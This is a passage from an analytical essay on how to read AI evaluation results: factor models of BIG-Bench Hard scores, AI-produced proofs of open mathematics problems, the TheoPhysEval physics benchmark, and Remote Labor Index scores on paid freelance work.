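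The average squared errors were 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the other ability-based method and 3.561 for size alone. Kearns had rescaled the scores, so these aren't percentage points. Both ability-based methods had lower errors than size alone on all 19 tasks. A model's results on other tasks therefore help predict how it will do on a new one. The gap between the two ability-based methods wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task, in which the solver works out when somebody could have visited a place.

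The predictions didn't have to generalize very far, though. Every "unseen" task came from the same benchmark in the same format, and Kearns could use most models' scores on each task to fit the link. Even so, the structured model's error ranged from 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins to 5.9 on the visiting-times task.

Whether models appear to have one general ability or several also seems to depend on how their scores are scaled. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and Kearns concludes that including size showed the single dominant factor to be an illusion. But Kearns also ran a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores, so that a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counted for more than a rise from 50 to 55. Its three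 largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the rescaling, rather than size, seems to have produced the change.

None of the three methods separates ability from prior exposure to the answers. BIG-Bench Hard was public throughout, and a model that had trained on its answers would have done well on all 19 tasks, just as the factor model predicts. If reasoning is a pattern of relations among many tasks and abilities, as Freiesleben holds, 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from one public source cover only a small part of it.

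### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems are the clearest test of whether a model can do more than recall, because a training set can't contain an answer that doesn't exist yet. Mathematics now has many results on such problems.

Models have improved quickly at mathematics. In September 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt recalled in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier AI systems "could not reliably add two numbers". They went on to saturate GSM8K's school arithmetic and the competition problems of MATH-500. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers set new Olympiad problems every year, but these follow a familiar pattern and a gifted teenager can solve them in an afternoon, whereas nobody who has tried an open problem has solved it.

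On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

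One of the checked proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the line where the real part equals 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line, but the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This proof required more than OpenAI's standard procedure. Within weeks, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis, according to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

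Most of the rival explanations for a pass are weak here. Nobody had posted the answers on a forum, and picking the longest option can't produce a proof that Lean accepts. Finding a counterexample might take less insight than writing a general proof, since a program can sometimes find one by searching through enough cases, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. In a wider tally of the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

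The models had certainly trained on the mathematical literature, including methods and partial results relevant to these problems. Every mathematician has also studied that literature, and knowing the published methods is part of the ability, so this exposure doesn't undermine the evidence.

One weakness is that a problem can be listed as open only because nobody has noticed the solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier. A model that reports such a solution may have found it in an old paper. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks the list, shows the resolved share rising from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent but doesn't identify the solutions that used AI. Overlooked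 solutions are a serious worry for obscure problems but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would have noticed a proof.

### What a hit rate shows

OpenAI's model made progress on 9.3 per cent of the 4,000 problems it tried, and fully solved about 6 per cent. OpenAI chose the problems, and nobody can say what a random sample of all open problems would look like, so we can't use these results to estimate the model's success rate on open problems in general. If OpenAI had drawn the 4,000 at random from a defined class, we would know the model's success rate on that class to within about one percentage point.

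The mathematician Tao (2026) explains that anyone can generate unlimited unsolved problems, for instance by asking for the digit of pi at some extremely distant position. Most are worthless because they are too easy or too hard for existing methods, or because the answer would teach us nothing. A pocket calculator would score 100 per cent on a list of ten thousand multiplications that no one has done before, while any system would score zero on a list of distant digits of pi.

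The published rates therefore vary a great deal. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's previous announcement implied a rate of 45 per cent. The fall to 9.3 per cent does not show that its models got worse. Epoch AI has a better design, with a fixed list of unsolved problems and a program to check proposed answers to each. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a grid is very hard to find but easy to check. In August 2026, before the autumn's wave of results, a comment on the site Understanding AI gave the score as three out of 50, mostly among the less interesting problems. Because the list is fixed, a later score will at least refer to the same problems.

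djbinder also used a list that no developer had picked, the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. This is overwhelming evidence of a change in what mathematicians and machines can do together. It isn't a model's success rate, because the count covers several systems and some human work with AI assistance, and leaves out the number of attempts. Famous problems also attract the most effort.

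Successes on such problems are much more informative than failures. One proof of a famous conjecture shows that the system could find that proof, even if it failed on every other problem it tried. Several hundred proofs from most areas of mathematics show that the ability is broad. But failures on the remaining 90 per cent are almost no evidence of how often the same model would fail on an ordinary research problem, since the list includes only problems that people had also failed to solve.

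### Fifty calculations in physics

The best evidence on ordinary research problems comes from physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 problems with known but unpublished answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day, and most physicists could attempt only a few. The organisers kept problems that AI could solve, so filtering by difficulty didn't bias the scores.

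Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it. One paper, for example, had worked out a property of black holes in five dimensions, and the problem asked for the equivalent in four. The solver has to find the method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. These are the scores with and without web access:

| Agent | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% |
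| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. No agent solved the remaining one, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. GPT-3.5 had made much the same mistake when it gave the standard answer about the transparent bag of popcorn. The black-hole problem therefore separated agents that could adapt a published method from those that could only reuse it, as a good altered item should.

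Chandra and colleagues can't rule out every leak, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems. The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers matched Astra's. This is reassuring, because a model reciting leaked solutions would have repeated the errors.

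Web access hardly changed the scores, although many problems need detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the field. Astra's score therefore reflects both extensive knowledge and skill in applying it. The test doesn't try to separate the two, which doesn't matter to someone who just wants the calculation done.

If the 50 problems were independent random draws, Astra's one failure would put an upper limit of about 9 per cent on its failure rate. But the problems came from experts whom the organisers knew, and a few are linked. GLM did worse with web access largely because one early sign error spread through a linked set. Each agent also had only one run. Even so, Astra probably does not have a high failure rate on calculations of this type. Its score is also much higher than models' scores on some physics tests that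 look easier. Faulty marking may explain part of that difference, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found through expert re-grading that leading physics tests had broken evaluations and were close to saturation.

Chandra and colleagues caution that a physicist reaches a well-posed calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory and finding a question worth asking. In their experience, which they acknowledge is not a measurement, agents are poor at switching to a more tractable question when the original one proves too hard, and tend to propose problems that people find dull.

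### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests a different kind of transfer by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Unreleased models had reached olympiad gold three months earlier, so the medal was a poor guide at that point to whether AI could do skilled work in general.

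By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 per cent, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those two models solved 92 and 98 per cent of the physics problems, and Astra had also saturated the ARC-AGI-3 games. They score near the maximum on exam-style tests but fell short of the professional on about four in five freelance projects.

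The percentages aren't directly comparable. The answer to a physics problem is one number, whereas a client wants a finished product, which one bad flaw can spoil. If a project had 20 steps and an agent got each one right 95 per cent of the time, it would complete only 36 per cent of projects without a mistake. An agent can therefore score low on long projects even if it usually gets each part right. The low score still matters to a client who needs the whole job done, and no exam score would have predicted 21 per cent for Astra and 41 per cent for Fable.

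The low scores of 2025 were also a poor guide to later scores. The best result rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so a gap between performance on exams and on paid work at one date is not evidence of a permanent limit.

### From mathematics to everyday questions

In Kearns's correlations, models that do better on one task tend to do better on others. This somewhat supports the idea that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can also work out that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. But the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, and an average across thousands of models doesn't show that a particular model has both abilities.

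There are also reasons to expect models to do better at mathematics than at questions like the car-wash one. A mathematical problem states everything that matters, whereas the car-wash question is hard because it leaves something out. Developers can have a program check millions of practice proofs and reward the correct ones, but a program cannot as easily check whether a reply took account of something the user never mentioned.

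The most recent scores on everyday questions are good but less impressive. On SimpleBench, the best models scored about the same as a small group of ordinary people, at a time when AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The most useful test would give one model both kinds of problem, but outsiders couldn't do this with the model behind the October results because OpenAI hadn't released it.

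The same caution applies to failures. If a model tells its user to walk to the car wash, that is a reason to check its everyday advice, but the mistake has no bearing on whether a proof Lean has accepted is correct.
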